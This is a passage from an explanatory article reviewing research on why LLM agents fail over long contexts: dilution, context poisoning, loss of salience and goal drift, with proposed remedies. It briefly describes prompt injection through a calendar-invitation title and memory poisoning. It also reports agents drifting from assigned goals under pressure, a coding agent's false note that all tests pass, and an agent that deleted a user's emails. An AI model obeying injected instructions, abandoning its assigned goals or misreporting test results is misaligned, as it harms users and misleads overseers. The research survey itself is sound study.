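In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether competition for attention fully explains the problem, in which case removing the competing text should remove it. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, split each into the evidence and the question, and put filler between them. In separate runs, they also asked the models to recite the evidence and the question exactly.

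When essays were added as filler, recitation held up much better than problem solving. At 30,000 tokens, the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems without error, as many as in short prompts, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. On the simple task of adding three variables from a list of 50, its accuracy fell by 59 points within 7,000 tokens, while its recitation fell by 8 points.

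This is dilution by the test in the first section, even though it looks like loss of salience, because the same model solves the same problem when the filler is gone. The recitations show only that the model could find the evidence when asked, not that it did so while solving the problem.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with spaces to make the filler less distracting. With 30,000 spaces, Llama still lost 48 points on adding variables, and Mistral-7B lost 30 on school mathematics. In one example, the prompt gave a model $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly wrote that $x_2$ equals 100, but then wrote that it could not work out $x_3$ because it did not have the value of $x_2$.

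Next they masked the filler, so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. This kept the number of competitors, $N$ in the formula, the same as in the short prompt. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy still fell from 97% to 47% on adding variables and from 57.3% to 7.3% on programming, and Mistral's fell from 64.5% to 49.4% on school mathematics. Competition for attention therefore can't be the only cause of dilution.

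The distance remained, because the masked tokens still counted as positions and the question came 30,000 positions after the evidence. Both models encode position as the distance between tokens, and Du and colleagues connect the losses to earlier findings that training leaves models biased towards some positions over others. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, likewise list too little training on rare positions as a cause of poor long-context performance, separately from what they call "softmax crowding". A long masked gap is also an unusual input, which may explain part of the loss.

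Du and colleagues conclude more broadly that length by itself does harm, partly because accuracy still fell by up to 20% when they put the evidence right next to the question and all the spaces before both. But the model could attend to the spaces in that test, so the spaces again competed with the evidence for attention. None of their experiments removes distance and competition at the same time. In models that encode only relative distance, removing both would leave almost the same computation as the short prompt, so length would have little left to affect.

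The larger commercial models in the study lost less. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and nothing on adding variables, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school mathematics. The results for Claude are harder to use, because its scores on two quite different tasks are identical at every length, which is probably a copying error.

### Where the item stands

Researchers first tested the effect of distance by moving a fact through a long prompt. They found that models answered best when the fact was near the beginning or the end and worst when it was in the centre, which Liu and colleagues called being "lost in the middle". Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, add that the end is usually a stronger position than the beginning in large models reading natural text.

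The coding agent's ban is near the beginning, which is a fairly good position. The new server address moves towards the middle as the history grows. But a good position isn't enough to prevent dilution. Du and colleagues put their evidence at the beginning in most tests and at the end in one, and accuracy fell in both positions.

Chroma tested 18 models in 2025 and reported in *Context Rot* that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits if developers put less text in their prompts. Du and colleagues, most of whom work at universities or Amazon, also found a decline, using different tasks. Both studies used models that are now at least a year old.

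### Reciting before answering

If a model can still recite relevant text but can no longer use it, the software can split the task into two steps. In the method Du and colleagues propose, the model first copies out everything relevant from the long prompt. The software then starts a new prompt containing only the copied text and the question. On school mathematics problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without any filler.

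Reciting helped GPT-4o less. On RULER, a synthetic long-context benchmark, it raised the model's score on the harder of two question-answering tasks from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens. On the easier task, it made no difference at 128,000 tokens.

Reciting addresses both competition and distance, because the final prompt is short. It requires an extra call, and it works only if the model copies the right material. In these tests the question shows what to look for. But when the coding agent has to change a database layout, it may well copy the server address and the details of the script, while nothing in the task indicates that it should look for a ban. If it leaves the ban out, the short prompt is worse than the long one, which contained it.

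### Where stronger models stand

The usual test of a long window is to hide a sentence, the "needle", in a large amount of text and ask the model to retrieve it. Strong models now do so well on the simple version that it hardly distinguishes them, so RULER and similar tests vary the number and type of needles. Even those results may not carry over to realistic material. MSA-4B's developers reported near-perfect needle scores on RULER, but on Gollapudi and colleagues' web search questions, its score fell from 93.8% with 500 documents to 16.0% with 10,000.

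The kind of lookup seems to matter more than the length of the context. In Zahn and Chana's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found single drug measurements almost without error in a nearly full window. Each question named the fact to find, so the right entry probably had a large score advantage, and the formula predicts little dilution in that case. Gemini-3-flash did badly on a collection full of documents that each looked like an answer.

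Salle and colleagues' coding agents give indirect evidence about longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every compaction threshold. Severe dilution between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens should have lowered scores with the longer histories, unless fewer compactions made up for it. An agent's mistakes also accumulate in its transcript and can cause further errors independently of dilution, so even a decline in such a run wouldn't show that length was responsible.

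Developers are also changing the architecture. According to Rizwan and colleagues, researchers found that a model with 15 billion parameters gave 46.7% of its attention to the first token, apparently because an attention head must distribute all its attention even when no token is useful. Adding a gate that lets the head output almost nothing cut this to 4.8%. When the researchers extended the models to 128,000 tokens, beyond their training length, the gated version scored 58.8 on the RULER benchmark and the ordinary one scored 31.7.

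Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with a window of one million tokens. It combines such gates with a fixed-size state, which replaces attention over the whole prompt in 69 of its 93 layers. Those layers no longer divide a fixed total of attention among a million tokens, but they have to compress everything they have read into the same limited space, so an old instruction could still fade for a different reason. Rizwan and colleagues note that the Kimi K3 report gives benchmark scores at a million tokens but doesn't measure where the attention goes. Their own models have only about one million parameters and didn't reproduce the published effect of gating, so their experiments can't show how well the design works at full scale.

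Even with these results, the strongest models of late 2026 remain largely untested in the coding agent's situation. Retrieval tests, including those with many needles, prompt the model for the hidden item, but the agent has to apply the ban concerning the production database while its prompt is about something else.

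## Context poisoning: how errors in the record produce more errors

In context poisoning, a false or faulty item, such as the coding agent's note that all tests pass, causes the harm, whereas saturation and dilution weaken true information. The model may build on the faulty item. It may also imitate it, because after a run of careless steps in a transcript, another careless step is a likely continuation.

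Irrelevant text does not poison the context, because it contains no false claim for the agent to believe and no mistake for it to copy. Contradictory text is a borderline case. If the transcript contains both the old and the new address of the test server, the old one poisons the context only if the agent uses it.

The definition covers accidental errors as well as attacks, though security researchers often mean attacks. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) uses "short-term context poisoning" for hostile instructions hidden in shared material, such as the title of a calendar invitation. The instructions take effect when the user asks Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events, and only for that session. Planting a hostile record in a persistent store is memory poisoning, which can affect every session that retrieves the record.

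### An agent with impossible goals

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the video game Pokémon Blue. The software kept the agent's actions in the prompt, replaced them with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. The agent also kept a list of goals.

False information about the state of the game sometimes got into both the goals and the summaries. The agent then pursued impossible or irrelevant aims, and the errors could take a very long time to undo. In one example, it planned to walk into a house and out again in the hope that a guard blocking an entrance would move. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini checked the same context for mistakes, but the false goals and summaries were in its prompt too, which made them hard for it to catch. Google found that this critic also caused some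 of the agent's fixations.

An error may become more convincing when it is repeated. In the earlier example, one success message from the shortened test run justified a probability of 0.8 that the full suite would pass. Suppose an agent found that message in its transcript, its summary and its goals, and treated the copies as three independent results. It would raise the probability to 64/65, or 0.98, without any new evidence.

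The episode that Google describes in most detail is weaker evidence of poisoning. In later remakes of the game, the player must bring a thirsty guard an item called TEA. The original has no such item, and any drink from a vending machine works, but the agent spent many hours looking for TEA. This error came from the model's training data, so the model might have made it again with an empty history. In a second run, with a prompt to play as a complete newcomer, the model avoided several errors of this kind. To find out whether the record is making an error persist, a tester has to change only the record.

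### Rewriting the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this with a task simple enough to score turn by turn. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word $k_t$, looks up its value $D[k_t]$ and adds it to a running total:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + D[k_t]$$

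It answers with the new total and shows no working. The task requires no planning and no outside knowledge.

If a model got each turn right with a constant probability of 0.99, it would have about an even chance of completing 69 turns without an error. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free after 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The growing length of the prompt or the errors already in it could have caused this decline.

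To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, a chosen share of which were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. Let $A(t, e)$ be the accuracy at turn $t$ when a share $e$ of the earlier answers is wrong. The two effects are

$$\text{length} = A(1) - A(100, 0), \qquad \text{self-conditioning} = A(100, 0) - A(100, e)$$

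If a history contains no errors, only its length can explain a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100. Two 100-turn histories with different numbers of errors are practically the same length, so any difference in accuracy between them comes from the errors. The researchers call this effect of errors self-conditioning. Testers can vary the errors in a stored memory in the same way.

A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right value to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the score counts only new mistakes.

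Both effects appeared. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models handled length better, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. But these models also became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning has the same source as a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. In both cases the model produces a likely continuation of the preceding text, and larger models are better at this.

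A simple model shows how such an effect can feed on itself. Suppose the error rate is $e_0$ with a clean history and rises by $c$ times the share of errors in the history. In the long run the two rates match, which gives

$$e = e_0 + c\,e, \quad\text{so}\quad e = \frac{e_0}{1-c}$$

If $e_0 = 0.02$, the error rate doubles to 4% when $c = 0.5$ and rises to 20% when $c = 0.9$. These values are invented, and the real relationship may not be linear.

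Qwen3 models that think, writing out a long passage of reasoning before each answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text, and the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns. The models also did not refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning.

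Prompting ordinary models (Gemma 3) to reason step by step did not stop them from self-conditioning when the history contained written working with errors. The models also stopped showing their working when earlier turns didn't include any, even though the prompt asked for it, so they were imitating the format of the record as well as its errors.

Failures on more realistic tasks look similar. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because the same weakness causes it each time, and reading a transcript can't rule this out.

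### When a wrong value stays wrong

That score doesn't count inherited mistakes, so it leaves out the most direct way for an error to spread. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off. The model processed a ledger one record at a time and at each step wrote down how many it had processed so far. With nothing added to the prompt, it never miscounted in 8,000 steps.

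At around step 100, Serval raised the count in one of the model's own lines by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, and about 20 steps later it was still exactly 10 too high. In another 20 runs, an exact reminder of the true count preceded every later message, and the model returned to the right number within two steps each time. The model was following its instructions, which were to carry the count forward, and it had no reason to treat its own previous line as wrong.

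Irrelevant text can cause the first error, which the record then preserves, so one failed run may involve two of the four failures. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every message, the count went wrong in all 20 runs of 400 steps and rarely recovered. In runs of 200 steps, it went wrong in 15 of 20. When every step also included an exact reminder, it went wrong in none, while neutral text of the same length didn't help.

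A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 14 runs long enough to judge, the count never recovered in 5, recovered only briefly in 1, recovered but later went wrong again in 4, and stayed right to the end in 4. The wrong lines already in the history can outweigh one correct line. Serval's reminders came from software that tracked the true count, and agents in ordinary use often have no such software.

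### Wrong drafts and reasoning models

A model with a flawed argument in its prompt has a better chance of recovering than one with a wrong count, because it can look for the flaw and start again. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning models do this, using 11 models and 8 tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and number puzzles. For each task, the three strongest open-weight models supplied the drafts, and the study kept only problems on which those models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. Each model then attempted every problem 16 times without a draft, 16 times with one wrong draft in the prompt and 16 times with two. The prompts with drafts included instructions to check each draft step by step, give a verdict and write a correct solution.

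The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four sets of competition problems, first without a draft and then with one wrong draft.

| Model | AIME 2024 (10 problems) | AIME 2025 (13) | HMMT 2024 (16) | HMMT 2025 (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.8 → 88.1 | 87.5 → 81.7 | 76.6 → 77.7 | 91.1 → 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 → 98.8 | 94.2 → 90.4 | 90.6 → 87.5 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 → 43.8 | 66.8 → 55.3 | 48.8 → 39.8 | 61.0 → 48.5 |
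| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 → 17.5 | 51.9 → 18.8 | 40.2 → 13.3 | 58.6 → 20.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 → 41.3 | 54.8 → 31.3 | 39.1 → 35.6 | 49.7 → 36.9 |

The sets are small. On AIME 2024, each figure comes from 160 answers to 10 problems, and GPT-5's drop is a single answer. GPT-OSS-20B lost between 27 and 38 points on all four sets, so its result doesn't depend on those 10 problems. Averaged over the four sets, GPT-5 lost about 3 points and Gemini 3 Pro about 2. Cheng and colleagues summarise the usual loss as 10 to 20%, which fits most of the open-weight models but not GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. They tested the commercial models only on competition mathematics because of the cost.

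Part of the loss comes from the instruction to check the draft. When the researchers removed that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B's score on HMMT 2025 rose from 20.5% to 42.3%, recovering more than half of the drop from 58.6%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change recovered only about a third of the loss, and it made Nemotron-32B worse. The wrong draft is therefore harmful even without the instruction, but the headline figure for GPT-OSS-20B overstates the harm from the draft alone.

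### How a rejected draft still shapes the answer

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to see what the models took from the drafts. In this game, the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. Any attempt can be written as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. The tree edit distance between two attempts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into the other.

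Suppose the goal is to make 24 from the numbers 8, 5, 2 and 1, and a wrong draft reads $(8-2)\times(5+1) = 36$. One correct solution, $(8-2)\times(5-1) = 24$, is a single edit away, because only the plus sign changes. Another, $8\times(5-2)\times 1 = 24$, is several edits away. A short edit distance means that an answer resembles the draft, but the answer may still be correct.

When the models saw the wrong draft, their answers to the puzzle were closer to it than when they worked without it. This was still true after the researchers removed a line from the prompt that let the models reuse good ideas from the draft. A longer prompt alone wouldn't make answers resemble the structure of a particular draft, so this result is better evidence of poisoning than the drop in accuracy.

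Cheng and colleagues labelled the draft "INCORRECT" several times in the prompt and warned the model against copying its answer, but this did not solve the problem. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B still scored 17.5%. Qwen3-32B rose from 41.3% to 48.8%, well below the 65.0% it scored without a draft. On MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge questions, five of the six models did better with a labelled draft than with none. Those questions are multiple choice, so it helps to know that one option is wrong.

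Labeling the final answer as wrong doesn't identify which step failed, and the whole argument stays in the prompt. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error when given its location.

Some models did recover when they found the error themselves. Nemotron-32B scored 93.3% on AIME 2024 in attempts where it had correctly rejected the draft, compared with 83.8% without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5% in such attempts, compared with 51.9% without a draft. Selecting these attempts favours runs that were already going well, which could explain some of Nemotron's gain but not GPT-OSS-20B's drop.

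### Does thinking protect a model?

Sinha and colleagues conclude that thinking fixes self-conditioning, but all the models in *Contextual Drag* think before they answer, and errors in their context still lead to more errors. Both teams tested Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and removed old reasoning from the prompt, so neither the choice of models nor the removal of reasoning explains the disagreement.

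The difference between the tasks is a more promising explanation. In the running sum, the history contains only numbers, and every word and value the model needs is still in the prompt, so a thinking model can work out the total without relying on its earlier answers. In *Contextual Drag*, the model has to find an approach, the draft already contains one, and the prompt includes an instruction to study the draft.

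The Game of 24 gives this explanation some support. Like the running sum, it needs only simple arithmetic, but it also requires a search, and Qwen3-32B's score fell from 78.5% to 43.4% after one wrong draft. The written working that misled the Gemma 3 models in the running-sum task is also consistent with the explanation, though those models had not been trained to think as the Qwen3 models had.

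The difficulty of the tasks could also be the cause. Adding one number per turn may be so easy for a thinking model that no history could make it fail, whereas Cheng and colleagues chose problems that strong models often get wrong. A better test would give thinking models a harder running sum, with flawed working written into the history. Until someone runs that test, the task explanation is plausible but unproven. The coding agent's transcript is full of diagnoses and plans, so it resembles the drafts more than the running totals. Its developers shouldn't assume that thinking will protect it, though the strongest models may lose only a few points.

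### Conversations that do not recover

The 39% drop that Breunig discusses comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of writing and coding tasks. When the request arrived in pieces over several turns, the models lost a little of their ability and much of their reliability. Laban and Hayashi conclude that a model that goes wrong in a conversation does not recover.

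Their comparison changes two things at once, because the model in the split conversation also starts with less information. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the root cause is a gap between what the user means and how the model interprets the request. They report that a method designed to narrow this gap recovers much of the lost performance. The two accounts are compatible, since an incomplete request can lead the model to make a wrong guess, which then stays in the record.

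Deleting the model's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages would help to show how much harm the record does. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that doing this sometimes leaves the quality of a conversation unchanged. The replies are therefore sometimes dispensable, but this finding doesn't show that they were doing harm.

### Getting the error out

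Most of this evidence favours removing a faulty item over warning the model about it. The most thorough way to remove it is to start again with an empty history. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refined its own answer, its accuracy declined with each round, whereas a majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate as attempts were added. But a restart also removes everything that was right, including the ban on writing to the production database, and it doesn't help if the false note is in a persistent memory that the next session loads.

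Trimming the history removes less. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B only the latest few turns of the running sum, and the fewer turns it saw, the longer it kept going. This works because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs. The coding agent, though, would lose the user's ban before the false note, as it would under saturation. Deleting only the agent's own messages would remove the note and keep the ban, but it would also delete the agent's account of what it had already tried.

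Rewriting the history keeps more of what is useful. In one method that Cheng and colleagues tested, the model first writes a strategy without seeing the draft, then uses it to decide which of the draft's steps to keep. On GPQA, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 26.7% to 43.7%, close to the 47.0% it scored without a draft. On HMMT 2025, the score rose only from 42.3% to 45.8%, well below the 58.6% it reached without a draft. Rewriting at least doubles the computation needed for an answer. Like asking the model to check itself at every turn, it also depends on the model's own judgement of what is wrong. When Sinha and colleagues tried such checks, Gemma 3 improved at first but then ran out of context window, and the thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

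Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over when a draft is wrong. They built 40,000 examples in which the model rejects a wrong draft and then solves the problem without mentioning it, and another 40,000 in which it accepts a correct draft and reuses the answer. With one wrong draft in the prompt, the trained model's score on a set of 10 AIME 2024 problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but its scores on the other three competition sets rose by only 2 to 7 points. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

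None of these methods reliably identifies which item is false. An agent needs evidence from outside the record to do that, and the coding agent can get it by running the full test suite. If the suite fails, the software should correct the note everywhere it appears, including in summaries and goals. A correction added only at the end would leave the earlier copies in the prompt, and Serval's single reminders often failed to override such copies.

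## Loss of salience: when an agent can state something and does not act on it

Even when the coding agent can state the ban on writing to the production database, the ban may have too little effect on what the agent does.

### Measuring influence

Salience is an item's influence on action relative to its importance. To measure the influence, a tester can run the same task with and without the item. Let $a^*$ be the action that item $r$ calls for, and $h$ the prompt:

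$$I(r) = P(a^* \mid h) - P(a^* \mid h \text{ without } r)$$

Suppose the agent stays off the production database in 80% of runs without the ban and in 85% with it, so the ban's influence is 5 percentage points. That could be enough for a preference about code style, but it is far too little for a rule that protects customer data. Importance depends on how much harm breaking the instruction would do, so the tester has to set it separately from the measured influence. Some memory stores also score records for importance, but those scores affect which records reach the prompt, not how the agent uses them.

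To check whether the agent can state the rule, the tester makes two copies of the session just before the decision. In one, the tester asks an open question, such as which rules apply to the databases. In the other, the tester gives the agent the task without mentioning the rule. Asking the question in the same copy would remind the agent of the rule. A question that contains the rule, like the one Yue asked her agent after it deleted her emails, proves little.

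If the agent states the rule but breaks it, the cause may still be dilution. Cutting the history is a quick check, but it removes the content as well as the length. A better test is to replace the history with neutral text of the same length. If the agent now complies, something in the history was outweighing the rule.

### A short prompt that fails and a long one that holds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* how quickly a standing instruction can lose its effect. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French" and an instruction to be joyful. At each round they swapped in a test question, and a program scored how well the answer followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less and less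 over eight rounds. It also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could only infer from that copy's messages.

These prompts were short, since Llama 2 models have a window of only 4,096 tokens. The researchers also tracked how much attention one head in a smaller Llama model gave the system prompt. The share stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote its reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If only the amount of text mattered, the share would have fallen steadily with every token. The study is from the early days of chatbots, though. Li and colleagues also did not ask the models to state their instructions, so some may have been unable to do so.

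Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to an assigned goal for more than 100,000 tokens of simulated stock trading. The same model abandoned its goal almost completely in a shorter run, where the goal was more plainly worded and persistent emails urged the opposite. Length alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent keeps to its instructions.

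### Knowing a preference and acting on it

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) applied the two-copy diagnostic to 1,000 preferences of 50 invented users in *Know It, Act on It*. They wrote each preference into the conversation history at three strengths. In the explicit version, for example, a user says that pollen gives them hay fever. In the incidental version, the user asks for help with an email that mentions sneezing and a meeting moved indoors. In the inferential version, the user describes watery eyes on windy days and asks for tablets that won't cause drowsiness, but never mentions an allergy.

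The "Know" test asks about a preference directly, such as whether the user has seasonal allergies. Without the history, the models answered fewer than 3% of these questions correctly. The "Act" test makes a request that the preference should affect, such as planning a spring picnic. GPT-5 compares the reply with one the tested model wrote without memory, and the reply passes only if it takes better account of the preference. The two tests run in separate sessions. The utilisation rate is the share of preferences passing the Know test that also pass the Act test.

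The 16 systems fall into five groups. In the first, four models read the full history of about 30,000 tokens. The other four groups all use GPT-4o-mini and give it material selected by keyword search, by similarity of meaning, from structured stores of facts, or from memories that the agent manages itself. The table gives percentages for six of the systems, with utilisation averaged over the three strengths.

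| System | Know: explicit | Know: incidental | Know: inferential | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, full history | 83.7 | 9.1 | 11.3 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o, full history | 99.0 | 37.2 | 60.7 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, full history | 99.5 | 56.1 | 80.9 | 57.0 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, full history | 99.3 | 49.0 | 80.4 | about two-thirds |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 86.7 | 16.8 | 13.7 | 17.2 |
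| Mem0, a store of extracted facts | 97.7 | 30.9 | 52.3 | 54.6 |

When users stated their preferences outright, GPT-4o could recall 99% of them but acted on only 37.9% of those it recalled. Preferences that came up incidentally were the hardest to recall, probably because the conversation was about something else.

Some of this gap arises because the full history dilutes the relevant facts. When Mem0 replaces that history with a few extracted facts, GPT-4o-mini acts on about three times as large a share of the preferences it can recall. The two shares cover somewhat different preferences, because Mem0 also improved recall, but the model is the same.

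Feng and colleagues examined the 722 cases in which Mem0 passed the Know test and failed the Act test. Adding the original conversation to the Act test prompt fixed 30.7% of them. They count these as retrieval failures, because the search had not found the right material for that request. In another 53.0%, the model failed with the conversation but passed when the prompt stated the preference in a plain sentence. They call these comprehension failures. In the remaining 16.2%, or about 117 cases, the model didn't act on the preference even when the prompt stated it plainly.

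Only these last cases are clearly a loss of salience. The retrieval failures are not, because the preference was missing from the prompt when the model had to act. The comprehension failures are harder to classify. They make up 34.8% of the failures even for explicit preferences, which required little inference. The model could probably have answered a question about that conversation. If so, the preference was available but did not affect what the model did. Loss of salience therefore accounts for between 16% and 69% of Mem0's failures.

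Some preferences matter more than others. A reply that ignores a user's fondness for virtual-reality games may be adequate, while one that ignores an allergy may not be. Feng and colleagues report that utilisation was lowest for health preferences across all systems, but their own breakdown contradicts this for the strongest models. Claude acted on 71.3% of the health preferences it recalled and 57.1% of the neutral ones, and Gemini on 61.8% and 51.6%. GPT-4o and Mem0 acted on health preferences less often than neutral ones, with rates of 15.5% and 34.4% for GPT-4o and 44.8% and 58.4% for Mem0. The finding is still a warning for anyone who builds a health assistant on a small model.

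### Past actions as a template

An agent's own record can also outweigh its instructions, because the model tends to imitate its past actions. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this tendency conversational inertia in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*. For instance, when a model writes the tenth word of a reply, it attends unusually strongly to words near the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the history grew, the model attended more to its own replies, about as much to the user's messages, and less to the system prompt.

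The researchers compared ways of handling the history in eight environments, including mazes, household tasks and online shopping. One method, called clipping, lets the history grow to 12 rounds and then cuts it back to the latest round. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with the full history, 64.9 with a sliding window of six rounds, and 68.9 with clipping. In the maze, clipping raised the model's score from 39.0 to 83.0. Clipping with a summary of the deleted rounds averaged 68.8, so the benefit came from removing the old actions, and the summary added little.

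Clipping also shortens the prompt, so these scores alone don't rule out dilution. Clipping doesn't always help. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores from 62.0 to 54.5 on the household tasks and from 45.5 to 39.8 on shopping.

Wan and colleagues also trained models to prefer the action they would choose after a short history over the one they would choose after a long history. This training needs no scores from the environment. It raised Qwen3-8B's average with clipping to 72.5, but the model still averaged only 59.0 with the full history.

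### Goal drift

In Arike and colleagues' simulation, an agent manages a portfolio under a system prompt to either maximise profit or minimise carbon emissions. The two goals require different stocks. The agent receives emails and news articles that favour the other goal but contain no orders to change. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that goes to stocks that suit the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

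After 30 simulated quarters, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a plain statement of the profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when given the emissions goal. Adding sentences that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case.

In a harder version, the agent has to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then return to its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Models were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

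To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift fell sharply in nearly every case, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. They then kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's own with random strings. The more of these strings the prompt contained, the higher the drift score. An agent that copies gibberish stops trading, so the higher score is more direct evidence of imitation than of a changed goal. They call the evidence only suggestive.

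At the end of each run with both the switch and the pressure, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was following. GPT-4o mini usually named a wrong one, so its drift may not be a loss of salience in the strict sense, which requires that the agent can still state the assigned goal. But an agent might truthfully name a wrong goal as the one it was following and still know which goal its system prompt assigned.

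The later study by Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gives a clearer case. They score the whole portfolio at each step:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, and $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that don't. A portfolio with three-quarters of its money in the right stocks scores 0.25. All the newer models' scores stayed at or near zero under the same kind of pressure for 30 steps.

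The researchers then let these models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. After a longer run that included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Most of the others invested new money correctly but left the old holdings in place.

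GPT-4o-mini's trades were faulty items in the record, so this run is also an example of context poisoning by imitation. It shows a loss of salience if the model states the right goal but keeps the wrong stocks.

The effect depends on the set-up. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt said the goal covered existing holdings, so part of the effect came from an unclear prompt. In a second simulation, of ordering patients in an emergency room, most models recovered from the inherited drift. That task is simpler, and the researchers ran it with only five random seeds, compared with ten for trading.

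### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to repeat the rule near the end of the prompt. Li and colleagues inserted the system prompt again before user messages, which helped most in the later rounds but used up much of the context window. They also tried split-softmax, which directly raises attention to the system prompt. If the system prompt receives a share $\pi$ of the attention, the method changes it to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. At $k = 0.5$, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.32. Split-softmax takes no room in the window, but it requires access to the model's internals, which commercial APIs don't offer. Applying either method more strongly lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test.

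A developer who repeats rules has to know which ones will matter, because a reminder containing two hundred rules would itself be a long text. The model also has to act on a plain statement, which GPT-4o-mini failed to do in Feng and colleagues' 117 cases.

A task list keeps the current goal and next steps in view, but it is designed for items that can be written as steps. The agent can tick off "Try the new layout on the test server", but the ban on production writes is never finished, so it needs a separate place on the list. Someone also has to keep the list accurate, since false goals on such a list misled the Pokémon agent.

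A more thorough approach keeps execution details away from the part of the agent that plans. In *HyMem* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a planner holds the goal, completed milestones, open questions and next steps. It hands each job to an executor, which starts with a fresh prompt, uses the tools and returns a short structured report. The software then discards the executor's prompt. Difficult subproblems go to a separate reasoning session, which also returns only its conclusions. The planner's notes are rewritten at intervals, for example after eight planner turns or ten tool calls.

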